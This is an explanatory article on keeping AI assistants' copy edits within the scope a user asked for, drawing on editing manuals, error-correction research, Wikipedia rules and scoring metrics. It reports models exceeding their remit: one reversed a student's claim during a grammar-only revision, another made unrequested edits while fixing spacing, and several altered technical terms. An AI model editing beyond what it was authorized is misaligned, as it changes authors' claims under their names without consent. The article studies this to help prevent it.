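# Keeping an AI assistant's edits within the scope the user authorized

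## What a request for a copy edit authorizes

Copy editing corrects a text's grammar, spelling, punctuation and consistency, and leaves the author's claims and voice unchanged. Writers now give this work to AI assistants as well as to human editors. The assistants are good at finding errors, but they also tend to change sentences that had nothing wrong with them, sometimes altering the author's claims. Preventing these changes is largely a technical problem, though it depends on first knowing what the user authorized.

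In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) report a case in which a model asked to correct grammar reversed one of the writer's claims. They had several models revise essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021. One student had argued that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", perhaps America was not ready for the cars. The researchers asked Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, for a grammar revision, meaning one that fixes surface errors and leaves the content alone. The revised version said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, so the student's reason now counted against the conclusion. The model also dropped the word "perhaps" and added a claim about production costs and a condition under which America would become ready. An expert's comments on the draft, which the model received with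 the request, may account for some of the new material but hardly for the reversal. The student's two sentences contained no grammatical error, so a proofreader would have left them unchanged.

An edit is one contiguous insertion, deletion or replacement in the original text. A copy edit corrects the language and leaves claims and voice in place. A substantive edit changes what a text claims, how strongly it claims it, what it includes or how it is organized, so deleting the single word "perhaps" is a substantive edit. The authorized scope of a request consists of the kinds of change and the parts of the text that the request covers, and any edit beyond that is out of scope.

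An edit can improve the text and still be out of scope. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025) describes an example from its data preparation. The researchers had collections of learners' sentences with human corrections, stored in a format that puts spaces around punctuation marks, and they asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B only to restore normal spacing. In 6 to 8% of the sentences, the model changed something else as well. The researchers then had 284 of the altered sentences from each of three collections checked by hand. Between 72 and 81% of the changes were necessary corrections, mostly of errors that the human annotators had missed. Another 10 to 13% either failed to fix the error or introduced one into a correct sentence. Someone who had asked for a grammar check would have welcomed most of these edits, but all of them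 were out of scope for a request to fix spacing. The researchers could separate the good edits from the bad only because they noticed the changes and reviewed them.

Scope creep is the accumulation of out-of-scope edits, within one response or over several. It is worse over several because each returned version becomes the starting point for the next. If the assistant changes "may reduce" to "reduces" in the first round, by the third round the stronger wording looks like the author's own choice, and an assistant trying to preserve the author's meaning will keep the mistake.

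### How editors divide the work

Professional editors agree on scope before they start, partly because their fees depend on it. Substantive editing, which deals with content and organization, comes before copy editing, and proofreading in the strict sense comes last. The proofreader checks a finished or typeset text for whatever earlier stages missed and changes as little as possible, since a late change can easily introduce a new error. Few people who use an AI assistant use these terms so strictly, and "proofread this" above a rough first draft generally just means "find my mistakes".

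*The Copyeditor's Handbook* (Amy Einsohn and Marilyn Schwartz, 2019), a standard manual in American publishing, distinguishes light, medium and heavy copy editing. The editor corrects errors at every level, so the levels differ mainly in how the editor treats passages that are correct but could be better.

| Level | Outright errors | Correct but wordy or awkward passages | Facts that look wrong |
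|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Correct | Leave alone; point out the worst without revising | Ask the author |
| Medium | Correct | Point out and suggest a revision | Check in standard reference works; ask the author |
| Heavy | Correct | Rewrite | Verify and revise |

A user who asks an assistant to fix typos or grammar is asking for light copy editing. An assistant that smooths every sentence has done heavy copy editing, and in the self-driving essay the model went beyond that. Abdulhai and colleagues cite the same handbook as the source of the norm that copy editors make small, targeted changes and keep the author's voice.

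*The Levels of Edit* is an older and more detailed scheme. Robert Van Buren and Mary Fran Buehler, who worked on technical publications at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote it in the 1970s so that engineers and their managers would know in advance what an editor would do to a manuscript. They split editing into nine types and combined the types into five levels. At the lightest level, the editor coordinates production and checks that the report complies with the laboratory's policy, but does little to the prose. Only the fullest level includes a substantive edit. Van Buren and Buehler also separated a "screening" edit, which catches errors such as misspellings and verbs that disagree with their subjects, from a fuller "language" edit. AI assistants fail to observe this separation more often than any other, since the fuller edit costs no more and so no budget rules it out.

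Professional associations divide the types of editing slightly differently. Editors Canada, for instance, treats stylistic editing, which includes improving flow, as a separate skill between structural editing and copy editing. Under that division, a person who asks an assistant to make a paragraph flow wants more than a copy edit, but still no changes to the content.

### Errors that need a guess

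Some errors have more than one possible correction, and the corrections mean different things. Any grammar checker will flag "The samples was stored at 4 °C", but it could be corrected to "the samples were" or "the sample was", which describe different experiments. In "We increased the dose from 50 mg to 20 mg", either the verb is wrong or the numbers are in the wrong order. An editor who knows the field may have a good idea which correction is right, but the author knows.

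In these cases editors write an author query, a note asking the author about the possible problem, and leave the text as it stands. They do this because a wrong guess can turn a harmless slip into a false statement under the author's name, and it is harder to notice than the original error. A reader who meets "the samples was" can tell that something went wrong, but a sentence changed on a wrong guess reads perfectly well, so nobody has any reason to look at it again.

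Queries take up the author's time, so a good editor does not query everything. If the previous sentence mentions "a single sample", the editor corrects the noun to match. If two repairs would mean the same thing, the editor picks the smaller. A query is worth writing when the possible corrections would make different claims and nothing in the text shows which is right. The need for a query is easy to forget because a language model can nearly always produce a *likely* correction. The plural may well be the likelier reading of a sentence about stored samples, but the frequency of a phrase in English prose is poor evidence of how many samples a particular laboratory had.

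### Minimal-edit and fluency correction

Computer scientists make the same division in grammatical error correction (GEC), the task of automatically correcting errors in a text. Much of the research uses writing by people who are learning English, and it has two established goals. In minimal-edit correction, as Staruch and colleagues describe it, the system fixes clear errors and makes no other improvements. In fluency correction, it may also rephrase the text to read as if a native speaker had written it.

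With a sentence such as "Alice have a cat", which they use as an illustration, the two goals give the same result. They come apart when a sentence is both wrong and unidiomatic. Suppose a learner writes:

> I enjoy to watch movies in my free time because it make my stress to go away.

Minimal-edit correction gives "I enjoy watching movies in my free time because it makes my stress go away." This fixes the three errors and keeps the rest of the learner's wording. Fluency correction might give "I enjoy watching movies in my free time because it helps me unwind." Many native speakers would say it this way, but it slightly changes the learner's meaning, since unwinding is milder than getting rid of stress.

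The choice between fluency correction and minimal-edit correction depends on what the writer wants. Replacing a correct but clumsy phrase is part of fluency correction, but in minimal-edit correction it is an overcorrection, a change to text that was already correct. In *When Less is More*, a post for CASS, Lancaster University's corpus linguistics center, a teacher of English in South Korea describes students who paste their writing into ChatGPT with the words "correct my English". They get back a polished paragraph that they could not have written and cannot fully follow, so they never find out what they got wrong. The teacher appeals to the Noticing Hypothesis, the idea that people tend to acquire a language form once they consciously notice it. A repaired verb is easy to notice when it is the only change, but not when the whole sentence has been rewritten. A job applicant who types the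 same words above a cover letter an hour before the deadline might be happy with the fluent version.

When the purpose is unclear, there is a case for making only minimal edits. Staruch and colleagues note that standard minimal-edit tests penalize a wrong change more heavily than a missed error because researchers consider a bad correction worse. Copy editors who write queries act on the same judgment. But this doesn't fully settle the matter, because an assistant told to fix only errors still has to decide what counts as one, and the line isn't always clear. Annotators reviewing Llama's unrequested changes needed a separate label for corrections that were acceptable but unnecessary. That label applied to 12% of the changes in one of the three collections, and to 3% and 5% in the other two.

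### What developers, publishers and Wikipedia allow

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behavior Anthropic intends for its Claude models, says that Claude should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". In its examples, giving only one word to a user who asks for a word that means happy is too literal, because several options would be more useful. A user who asks for better flow in an essay "likely doesn't want radical changes", so substantive edits to the content would be too liberal.

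Several neighboring passages about code also apply to editing. Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one it was asked about, "but not necessarily fix" them, much as a copy editor raises a query with the author. If the user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concern but should then fix it the user's way. The user also has standards too obvious to mention, such as keeping to the same programming language. In prose, the equivalents would be keeping to British spelling or the first person. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

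These passages are statements of intent. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior may not always match the document. The Claude model's grammar revision of the self-driving essay is the kind of mismatch they have in mind. The passages still establish what would count as a failure.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. The default behaviors in the first version, announced in 2024 in *Introducing the Model Spec*, already included asking clarifying questions when necessary and being as helpful as possible "without overstepping". This gives an editor less guidance than Anthropic's essay example, because it states the principle without specifying which changes would overstep a request to tidy a paragraph.

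Wikipedia's editors had to be more definite because they were writing a rule that people would have to follow and enforce. On March 20, 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, the volunteers who run the English edition agreed to prohibit the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles, with an exception for help with one's own writing. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models first allowed editors to have a model suggest "refinements". By March 27, the wording had changed to "basic copyedits", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). The new phrase is much narrower, because almost any rewording can pass for a refinement, while the recognized meaning of a basic copy edit excludes most rewording.

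The exception applies only if the writing is the editor's own, a human reviews the suggestions, and the model introduces no content. Editors may incorporate "some of" the suggestions, which suggests that they choose among separate edits rather than accept a whole new version. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models also describes a risk specific to encyclopedias: a model can go beyond the request and change the meaning so that the cited sources no longer support the text. The footnote stays in place, so the next reader can't see the problem without opening the source. Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar rule in May, as InternetUA reported in *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). It lets editors use models to proofread their own text, for example to find mistakes or check spelling.

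Academic publishers can be more permissive, because their rules mostly cover what authors must disclose, not what they asked an assistant to change. In 2024, Springer Nature's policy exempted "AI assisted copy editing" from the disclosure it required for other uses of language models. The policy defined this as improving readability, style and tone as well as correcting errors, and excluded generative editorial work and autonomous content creation. A professional editor would consider much of this stylistic editing. An assistant asked to fix the commas in a paper would exceed its scope by adjusting the tone, even if the journal allowed that change without disclosure.

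### Inferring scope from the request

People want very different things from a writing assistant. In an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 55 participants had access to a language model while they wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Some asked it to review their writing, others had it write the whole essay, and 12 would not let it generate any of their text. Because users differ this much, an assistant has to infer the scope of its edits from the request and its context rather than from what the average user wants.

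The verb is the best single clue to how much the user wants changed. "Proofread", "correct" and "fix" suggest correcting errors. "Polish", "tighten" and "smooth" also cover wording that was already correct, and "rewrite" and "rework" extend to organization. "Edit" on its own could mean nearly anything. "Improve" is almost as vague, but its object often clarifies the scope, since "improve the grammar" is a much narrower request than "improve the argument".

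When a user names part of a text, that part is the outer limit for edits. If someone asks for help with the second paragraph, an edit to the third is out of scope even when it corrects a real mistake. The assistant should mention the mistake instead. It should also mention any inconsistency with the rest of the document, such as a name spelled differently in the second paragraph than elsewhere.

Genre determines which features of a text are deliberate. A magazine writer may welcome synonyms for a word used four times in a paragraph, but a contract repeats a word because the parties have defined it, and a synonym could create a dispute. Dialogue in a novel can be ungrammatical on purpose. In a scientific paper, "may" and "suggests" mark how far the evidence goes, and an editor who reads them as timidity is mistaken. Quotations are off limits in all these genres, even when they contain errors.

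Earlier turns in a conversation also count, but restrictions carry over more readily than permissions do. If the user wrote "leave my sentence fragments alone" five messages ago, that presumably still holds, because people do not expect to repeat themselves. Permission to rewrite the introduction, however, does not extend to the conclusion, and assuming that it does is one way scope creep starts.

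The following passage, from an imaginary report on school attendance, shows what three common requests allow.

> Our results suggests that the new timetable may reduce abscences. They fell in four of the six schools. In the other two there was no change, this could be because they started late.

**"Fix typos."** Hardly anyone uses "typo" to mean only a slip of the fingers, which in this passage would certainly cover only "abscences". The user would be annoyed to get the passage back with "results suggests" still in it, and probably also with the comma that joins two complete sentences near the end. So the assistant changes "suggests" to "suggest" and "abscences" to "absences", and replaces the comma with a semicolon. It does not lengthen the short second sentence.

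A request to "polish this" lets the assistant change the wording but not the claims. A reasonable result would be: "Our results suggest that the new timetable may reduce absences, which fell in four of the six schools. The other two saw no change, possibly because they started late." This version rewrites the sentences but keeps "suggest" and "may", replaces "could be" with "possibly", and still reports the two schools that saw no change. A version that began "Our results show that the new timetable reduces absences" would sound more polished to many readers, but it would change the finding.

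A request to "make it flow" is about how the sentences connect, so it covers transitions, word order, and perhaps sentence order. The assistant could write, "Our results suggest that the new timetable may reduce absences. In four of the six schools they fell. In the other two, however, there was no change, which could be because they started late." Connecting words need care because many of them make claims. "However" marks a contrast that was already in the passage. If the assistant had written "As a result, absences fell in four of the six schools", it would have asserted that the timetable caused the fall, which the author had avoided saying.

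None of the three requests makes clear what "they started late" means. In a report about timetables, it could mean that the two schools adopted the timetable later than the others or that their school day begins later in the morning. An assistant asked to improve the flow will be tempted to write something like "possibly because they adopted it later", which reads better but is a guess. The assistant should leave the phrase as it is and add a query beside it.

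A query of that kind accompanies the finished edit, so it delays nothing. Asking *before* editing is a bigger imposition, and it is worthwhile when the chance of having misread the request, multiplied by the harm the misreading would do, outweighs the bother of answering. For a three-sentence email, the assistant should nearly always go ahead, since the user can see at a glance if the result is wrong. But "Edit this" above a forty-page report could mean anything from fixing commas to reorganizing the text, and a wrong guess could leave the author picking through changes for an afternoon. One question, such as whether to correct only errors or also work on the style, removes most of that risk.

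It is often better to take the narrower reading of a request, make those edits, and offer the wider ones in a sentence. An author who wanted more can ask for it in a minute, but one who wanted less must find and reverse every unwanted change, and may miss some. The narrower reading also makes sense when a model runs inside an automated process and nobody is there to reply. But Askell and colleagues insist that an unhelpful response is never automatically the safe one, and a user who asked for polish and got three corrected typos has a fair complaint. The narrow reading is for requests that are actually ambiguous, and "polish this" plainly asks for more than spelling corrections, even if it leaves other things open.

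## Telling a minimal edit from a substantive one

Even when an assistant understands that a user wants only a copy edit, it still has to judge whether each change is minimal or substantive. Some changes are easy to classify. Correcting "abscences" to "absences" is minimal, while adding a claim about production costs is substantive. Many others are harder, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym or moving a clause to the front of a sentence. Researchers who study revision have classified such changes for more than forty years, mainly to learn how students and Wikipedia's volunteers write.

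### Surface changes and changes of meaning

The composition researchers Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte published the best-known division of edits in 1981. As Guislain (1988) describes it in *Revision*, surface changes neither add information to a text nor remove it. They are either formal changes, such as corrections to spelling and punctuation, or paraphrases. Text-base changes add or remove content. Faigley and Witte divided these into macrostructure changes, which would require changing a summary of the text, and microstructure changes, which would not.

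The summary test is too coarse for copy editing. In the report on school attendance, changing "four of the six schools" to "five of the six schools" might not change a summary, but it would make the report wrong. A copy edit therefore has to avoid microstructure changes too. Listing modality (the grammar of words like "may" and "must") with tense among the formal changes is also awkward. Taken literally, it would make changing "may reduce" to "reduces" a surface change, although that edit presents a possibility as a fact.

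Later schemes mostly keep the top-level division, but they draw the line in different places. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of this research, traces the division through work on Wikipedia and academic writing. In *A Corpus-Based Study of Edit Categories in Featured and Non-Featured Wikipedia Articles*, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2012) count any insertion or deletion of information as a text-base change, however short, such as the deletion of a single word from "it is not a sacrament". They count corrections, paraphrases and the moving of whole lines as surface changes.

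In *Identifying Semantic Edit Intentions from Revisions in Wikipedia* (2017), Yang, Halfaker and colleagues sorted revisions by the editor's purpose instead. They pointed out that someone who deletes a sentence may be simplifying a paragraph or vandalizing it, and that both look the same in a list of operations. Their 13 purposes include copy editing, which they define more broadly than we do here, to include rephrasing and changes of tone. Purpose is also a poor guide when the editor is a language model. The model that reversed the student's claim about self-driving cars had been instructed to correct the grammar, so anyone labeling its edits by those instructions would class the reversal as a copy edit.

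The scheme closest to this problem is in *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022), the collection of student essays that contains the self-driving example. Its surface revisions cover word usage, spelling and grammar, and organization. Its content revisions cover claims, evidence, reasoning, rebuttals, general content, and precision, which means making a sentence more specific or more general. One writer, giving an example of a place with limited electronic communication, changed "China" to "mainland China". The annotators marked this as a content revision because it excludes some regions from the claim, even though it looks like a change of wording.

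An edit labeled as surface may still change the meaning or exceed what the author asked for. One of the collection's examples of word usage changes "rather antisocial" to "somewhat antisocial", though many readers find "rather" stronger. These researchers also count reorganization as a surface edit, because moving a paragraph may leave every claim intact, but professional editors treat it as substantive work. Under either classification, a request for a proofread doesn't cover reorganization.

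### How well people agree

There would be little point in asking an assistant to apply these labels if trained people could not agree on them. Agreement is usually measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kashefi and colleagues had three experts label edits as surface or content. Kappa was 0.92 when the experts labeled each changed phrase separately and 0.71 when they gave the whole sentence one label. With all nine categories, kappa fell to 0.78 for phrases and 0.65 for sentences.

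The gap between phrases and sentences arises because a revised sentence often contains several edits made for different reasons. One writer added "While" to the beginning of a sentence, changed the period to a comma and attached a new claim. Under the sentence-level rules, a revision is labeled only by its most important purpose, so this one counts as a change of claim and the other two edits go unrecorded. An assistant that judges whole sentences can make the opposite mistake and allow a new claim because the sentence also contains a real correction.

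A kappa of 0.92 is very high, and it comes from five essays coded by people who had trained together. Agreement is usually lower. Daxenberger and Gurevych report 0.67 on a similar scale for their 21 categories. *UNIT* (Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut, 2025) merged 24 schemes with 232 categories into one and tested it on two collections of edits. Trained annotators reached a kappa of only 0.40 on one and 0.41 on the other, compared with 0.37 and 0.29 using two existing schemes.

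Most of the disagreement seems to be about improvements to correct text. Yang and colleagues measured agreement with Cronbach's alpha, which was 0.80 for copy editing but only 0.39 for clarification, meaning edits that explain an existing point without adding information. In *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (2022), by Du, Raheja and colleagues, annotators did not reach a consensus on 1,023 of the 1,601 edits that involved clarity. In *Annotation and Classification of Sentence-level Revision Improvement* (2019), seven people judged whether revisions to student essays were better than the originals, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance. Kappa, a different measure of agreement, was 0.263 even for the revisions on which at least five of them gave the same answer.

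"Does this phrase change the content?" is a much better question to build a procedure on than "Is this clearer?" or "Is this better?", because people with some training can answer it fairly consistently.

### Why size does not decide

Counting changed words is a convenient but imperfect way to tell a minimal edit from a substantive one. Among the phrase-level edits in the ArgRewrite essays, content changes averaged nine words and surface changes averaged five. Bronner and Monz (2012), in *User edits classification using document revision histories*, trained a program to separate factual edits from fluency edits. They compared it with a method based on edit distance, roughly the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into the other, which they called "simple yet effective". Their program also used parts of speech, names and how probable the wording was.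 It classified 88% of edits correctly, significantly better than the edit-distance method.

Relying on length can also fail badly. When Kashefi and colleagues gave whole-sentence revisions to a program trained on phrases, it did no better than always guessing the more common label. They suspect it labeled nearly every sentence a content change because sentences are longer than phrases.

The word "not" in the sacrament example is only three letters long, whereas alphabetizing a reference list of eighty entries moves hundreds of words and corrects an inconsistency without changing any claims. (Alphabetizing the author names on a scientific paper would be a substantive edit, because in many fields their order shows who did most of the work.) Software that compares two versions can further exaggerate the size of an edit. Lan, Zhang and Dragut explain that ordinary string-matching methods handle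 movement badly, so a sentence that has only moved may appear as one long deletion and one long insertion.

Moving a phrase can change a sentence's meaning even when the words stay the same. In *WikiAtomicEdits*, Faruqui, Pavlick and colleagues (2018) asked people where to insert a phrase that a Wikipedia editor had added to a sentence. They then examined 100 sentences in which someone had chosen a different place from the editor. The two versions meant the same in 49 sentences, differed significantly in meaning in 22, and showed minor differences or ambiguities in 13. The other 16 were apparently annotators' mistakes.

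### Five questions for each edit

Meaning therefore has to be checked directly. The following questions apply to one edit at a time, with the surrounding text in view:

1. Was there an error here?
2. Is this the smallest change that fixes it?
3. Do the old and new versions each imply the other?
4. Does the edit change the certainty, scope, agency or emphasis?
5. Does it remove a choice the author made on purpose?

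A copy edit should get a yes to the first three questions and a no to the last two. An edit that preserves the meaning but fixes no error is an overcorrection, which is neither minimal nor substantive, and the assistant should undo it if the user asked for typo fixes. If the user asked for polish, only the last three questions apply.

Naming the rule that the original broke helps answer the first question. Under the ArgRewrite annotators' guide, an edit similarly counts as a grammar or spelling correction only if the original contained a mistake and the edit addressed it. "The results suggests" breaks an agreement rule found in any grammar book. No comparable rule forbids starting a sentence with "But" or using "important" twice in a paragraph. If the only reason for an edit is that the new version reads better, the answer to the first question is no.

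The second question catches rewrites that go further than a real error requires. Another student in the collection wrote that the benefits of a system of self-driving cars "rises to the forefront". Deleting the "s" from "rises" fixes the error. Abdulhai and colleagues show that an OpenAI model, asked for a general revision of the same paragraph, replaced the student's conclusion with the claim that "a careful assessment shows" that the benefits outweigh the risks. That request allowed more than a copy edit would, but fixing the verb didn't require a new conclusion, and the student's paragraph contained no such assessment. The smallest change is the one that alters the author's wording least, which usually but not always means changing the fewest letters.

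One sentence implies another if the second must be true whenever the first is. If the old and new versions imply each other, they make the same claim. If only the old version implies the new one, the edit has weakened the claim or dropped part of it, as when "all the patients recovered" becomes "most of the patients recovered". If only the new version implies the old one, the edit has strengthened the claim or added to it. If neither implies the other, the edit has replaced the author's claim with a different one.

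The fourth question partly repeats the third, focusing on the places where people most easily miss a difference. Changing "some patients" to "patients" widens the scope. Changing "The nurse gave the patient the wrong dose" to "The patient received the wrong dose" removes the agent. Emphasis needs separate attention because it can change while the facts stay the same. A hospital committee would probably read "The drug is effective but expensive" as advice against buying the drug and "The drug is expensive but effective" as advice in favor.

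A yes to the last question can overturn the answer to the first. A sentence fragment breaks a rule, but if a writer uses fragments throughout an essay, they are part of how it is meant to sound. Repetition across the text and explicit instructions are both good evidence that the writer chose a construction deliberately. A single odd construction is weaker evidence, so the assistant has to rely more on the other questions.

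### The self-driving sentences, edit by edit

In Claude Haiku's grammar revision, the two sentences on self-driving cars contain six edits. All six fail the first question because there was no error to correct. The third question shows how far each edit moved from what the student wrote. Two of the edits depend on each other and share a row.

| Edit | Which version implies the other | Effect |
|---|---|---|
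| "lingering" removed before "tension" | Old implies new | The tension need not last |
| "and last until production costs are reduced" added | New implies old | The transition now has an end, and it depends on costs |
| "perks" to "drawbacks", and "persistent cons" to "benefits" | Neither | The comparison is reversed |
| "perhaps" removed | New implies old | A tentative conclusion becomes a flat statement |
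| "until we can implement them efficiently" and a further phrase added | New implies old | The country's readiness gets a condition |

The paired edits show that checking one edit at a time can miss a change in meaning. If the model had changed only "perks", the sentence would have meant that the drawbacks do not outweigh the persistent cons, which is close to nonsense. The meaning reverses only when both replacements are made. ERRANT, a tool that sorts corrections by grammatical type, would register little more than nouns replacing nouns. When two edits fall in the same clause, it's safest to apply the third question to the whole clause.

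The student's wording means that the benefits are no greater than the drawbacks, while the revision means that they are no less. Both can be true only if the benefits and drawbacks are equal. The student presumably doesn't think they are, having called the cons "persistent" and concluded that the country isn't ready.

The changes in the first two rows are easier to overlook. In the original, the *tension* lingers, but in the revision the *transition phase* lasts, because "last" now shares its subject with "would cause". A hurried reader will find something about duration in both versions and may miss the change. The long addition at the end also affects emphasis, since "to truly reap their advantages" presupposes that the cars have advantages worth waiting for. "Perks" and "cons" are informal words that suit a student's opinion piece. Even an accurate paraphrase with "benefits" and "drawbacks"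 would have lost that informality without making the text more correct.

### Hard cases

Edits to hedges are hard to classify because people disagree about how strong a statement is. In a 2014 study by Tan and Lee, which *Annotation and Classification of Sentence-level Revision Improvement* cites for comparison, nine annotators compared the strength of 500 pairs of sentences, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.242). An assistant therefore can't assume that the author will find "suggests" and "indicates" interchangeable. The safe course in a copy edit is to leave every marker of certainty alone unless it is ungrammatical. Even when a correction is needed, as in "The drug may reduces pain", the editor could delete either the "s" or "may". Both edits are tiny, but only deleting the "s" keeps the claim as cautious as the author made it.

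Technical terms often look like clumsy ordinary language. In *ScholarGEC* (2025), Kong, Wang and colleagues gave several chatbots a Chinese sentence about a climate-sensitive lake that produces a series of "mineral constituents" as sediment settles. Its only error was a wrong character in the phrase for "a series of". The chatbots fixed that phrase but also changed "mineral constituents". ChatGPT 4o mini shortened it to "minerals", Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 made it "mineral combinations", and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 4.0 wrote of sediments composed of minerals. "Mineral constituent" is an established term in geology, so the correct edit would have left it alone.

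Qwen also changed "sensitive to climate change" to "due to the impact of climate change". The original describes a property of the lake, while the new version means that climate change has affected it. An editor can notice this by asking the third question, without specialist knowledge. Technical terms are harder to judge, because an editor outside the field can't be sure which phrases have a fixed meaning. Clues in the text include a definition, an abbreviation or the same phrase recurring word for word. In a machine learning paper, "accuracy" and "precision" are different measurements, and swapping them to avoid repetition would make the results false.

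Whether a sentence in dialect contains an error depends on which grammar the editor applies. In African American English, "she be working" means that she works regularly. An editor who "corrects" this to "she is working" changes the meaning from a habit to something happening now. By contrast, "the car needs washed", which is ordinary grammar in parts of Scotland and the American Midwest, means the same thing as "the car needs to be washed". Making that change would be reasonable if the author were writing for a publication that requires standard English, but in a memoir or a line of dialogue it would remove a deliberate choice. If a form appears consistently across the text, an editor should doubt that it is an error.

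Quotations need a different test because they are supposed to give someone's exact words. If a witness said "I seen him leave" and the edited report has "I saw him leave", the meaning is the same but the report is no longer accurate. The same applies to the titles of published works, the wording of survey questions, and copied error messages. If an assistant has the source, it can still check a quotation against it and correct the author's copying mistakes.

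In a contract, punctuation can change what a party must do. Suppose a contract says, "The supplier shall replace parts which fail within a year." Many American style guides prefer "that" here, and an automatic checker may suggest either "that" or a comma before "which". Changing the word keeps the limit on what the supplier must replace. Adding the comma removes it, because the supplier must then replace the parts in general, and "which fail within a year" only describes them. British usage accepts the original, so a British contract would need neither edit. Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut mention legal documents among the kinds of text on which their scheme is still untested, so the agreement figures from essays and encyclopedias may not carry over.

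Finally, some ungrammatical sentences have no clear meaning to preserve. "The director advised to resign" can be repaired by adding a single word, with results such as "The director was advised to resign" and "The director advised them to resign". The director may be about to leave the job in the first version, but somebody else may be in the second. Comparing the new version with the old one, as in the third question, doesn't show which repair is right, because the old one could mean either. Unless the surrounding sentences settle the meaning, even a one-word repair calls for an author query.

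## Scoring edits against human corrections

An editor can ask five questions about every edit in one report, but not about the thousands of edits that a dozen systems make on a test set, so researchers in grammatical error correction score edits automatically. They have people correct texts that contain errors, use the corrected versions as the reference, and measure how closely each system's edits match the human ones. These scores can show how often a system changes text that needed no change, but they depend heavily on what the reference contains and on how the formula weights different kinds of mistakes.

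### From two texts to a list of edits

A scoring program compares two versions of a sentence to find what changed. It first aligns the words, usually by minimizing edit distance. There are often several ways to divide the same change into edits, and the choice can affect the score.

*Better Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Dahlmeier and Ng, 2012) gives an example from an earlier competition in which the official scoring script marked a correction wrong even though the annotators had approved the resulting wording. A competitor changed "feeds word into" to "feeds a word into", and the annotators had listed "a word" and "words" as acceptable replacements for "word". The script recorded the change as an insertion of "a" and found no such insertion in the reference, so it counted the change as an error.

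Their solution, the MaxMatch (M2) scorer, divides the changes into edits in the way that best matches the reference. It builds a network of all the shortest routes from the original to the corrected sentence, then adds longer edits that may include up to two unchanged words. Each edit has a weight, and edits that match the reference get a large negative one, so the route with the lowest total weight contains as many matching edits as possible. For the strongest system in that competition, M2 found 155 valid edits where the official script had found 141.

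M2 is also lenient in a less useful way. It merges wrong edits that are close together, as Bryant, Felice and Briscoe (2017) point out in *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction*. A system that changes "is a cat" to "are a cats" has made two bad edits, but M2 counts one. This is a drawback for measuring overreach, because unnecessary edits tend to cluster when a model rewrites a phrase.

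Bryant and colleagues built ERRANT, which extracts the edits first and scores them afterward. Its alignment favors pairing words that share a part of speech or a dictionary form, and it divides the reference and the system's output into edits by the same rules. In an example from their slides, a learner writes "He only can look at the TV in the night", and the corrected version reads "can only watch TV at night".

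ERRANT finds five edits here. "Only can" becomes "can only", "look at" becomes "watch", "in" becomes "at", and "the" disappears twice. It then labels each edit with one of 25 categories, using about 50 hand-written rules.

| Group | ERRANT's categories |
|---|---|
| Choice of word | Adjective, adverb, conjunction, determiner, noun, particle, preposition, pronoun, verb |
| Form of word | Adjective form, noun inflection, noun number, noun possessive, verb form, verb inflection, subject-verb agreement, verb tense, morphology (such as "quick" to "quickly") |
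| Spelling and marks | Spelling, orthography (capitals and spaces), punctuation, contraction |
| The rest | Word order, other, unknown |

Most labels can also carry a prefix showing whether a word was missing, unnecessary or in need of replacement. Five researchers checked the labels on 200 edits and rated 96% of them good or acceptable. The breakdown can show gaps that are hidden in an overall score. For example, one system in the 2014 competition described below came third overall without trying to delete any unnecessary words.

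Labels help check scope when the request names a type of error. If a user asks only for spelling corrections, an evaluator can count every edit with another label as out of scope. This method can miss some out-of-scope edits, though, because ERRANT labels "color" to "colour" as a spelling edit. It also labels changes to modal verbs, such as "could" to "should", as verb tense edits. An edit from "may reduce" to "reduces" would probably be grouped with routine tense corrections, although it changes the strength of the claim.

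### Precision, recall and F0.5

ERRANT counts an edit as correct only if its position and its new wording both match the reference. Correct edits are true positives (TP). Edits that the system made but the reference lacks are false positives (FP), and edits in the reference that the system did not make are false negatives (FN). The two basic scores are:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

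A system can push up either score at the expense of the other, so researchers combine them. Until 2013, the main competition in the field, run by the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL), used F1, which treats precision and recall equally. For the next competition, in which teams corrected essays by non-native speakers of English, CoNLL (2014) changed to F0.5:

- F0.5 = (1.25 × precision × recall) / (0.25 × precision + recall)

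The organizers reasoned that people accept a grammar checker only if its corrections are reliable. CoNLL described the new score as weighting precision twice as much as recall. The preference looks stronger if we rewrite the formula in terms of edits:

- F0.5 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FP + FN)

In the denominator, one false positive weighs as much as four missed corrections.

Suppose a text needs 10 corrections. Editor A makes 6 edits, of which 5 are right and 1 is unnecessary. Editor B makes 24 edits, of which 9 are right, 14 change text that was already correct, and 1 is a failed attempt to fix the remaining error. ERRANT counts B's failed attempt twice, as a false positive and as a miss.

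| | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor A | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 25/34 = 0.74 |
| Editor B | 9/24 = 0.375 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 45/106 = 0.42 |

For an author who wanted typos fixed, A leaves five errors and makes one unwanted change, while B leaves one error and makes 14 unwanted changes that somebody then has to find. A scores clearly higher than B on F0.5. It also scores higher on F1, but by much less (0.63 to 0.53).

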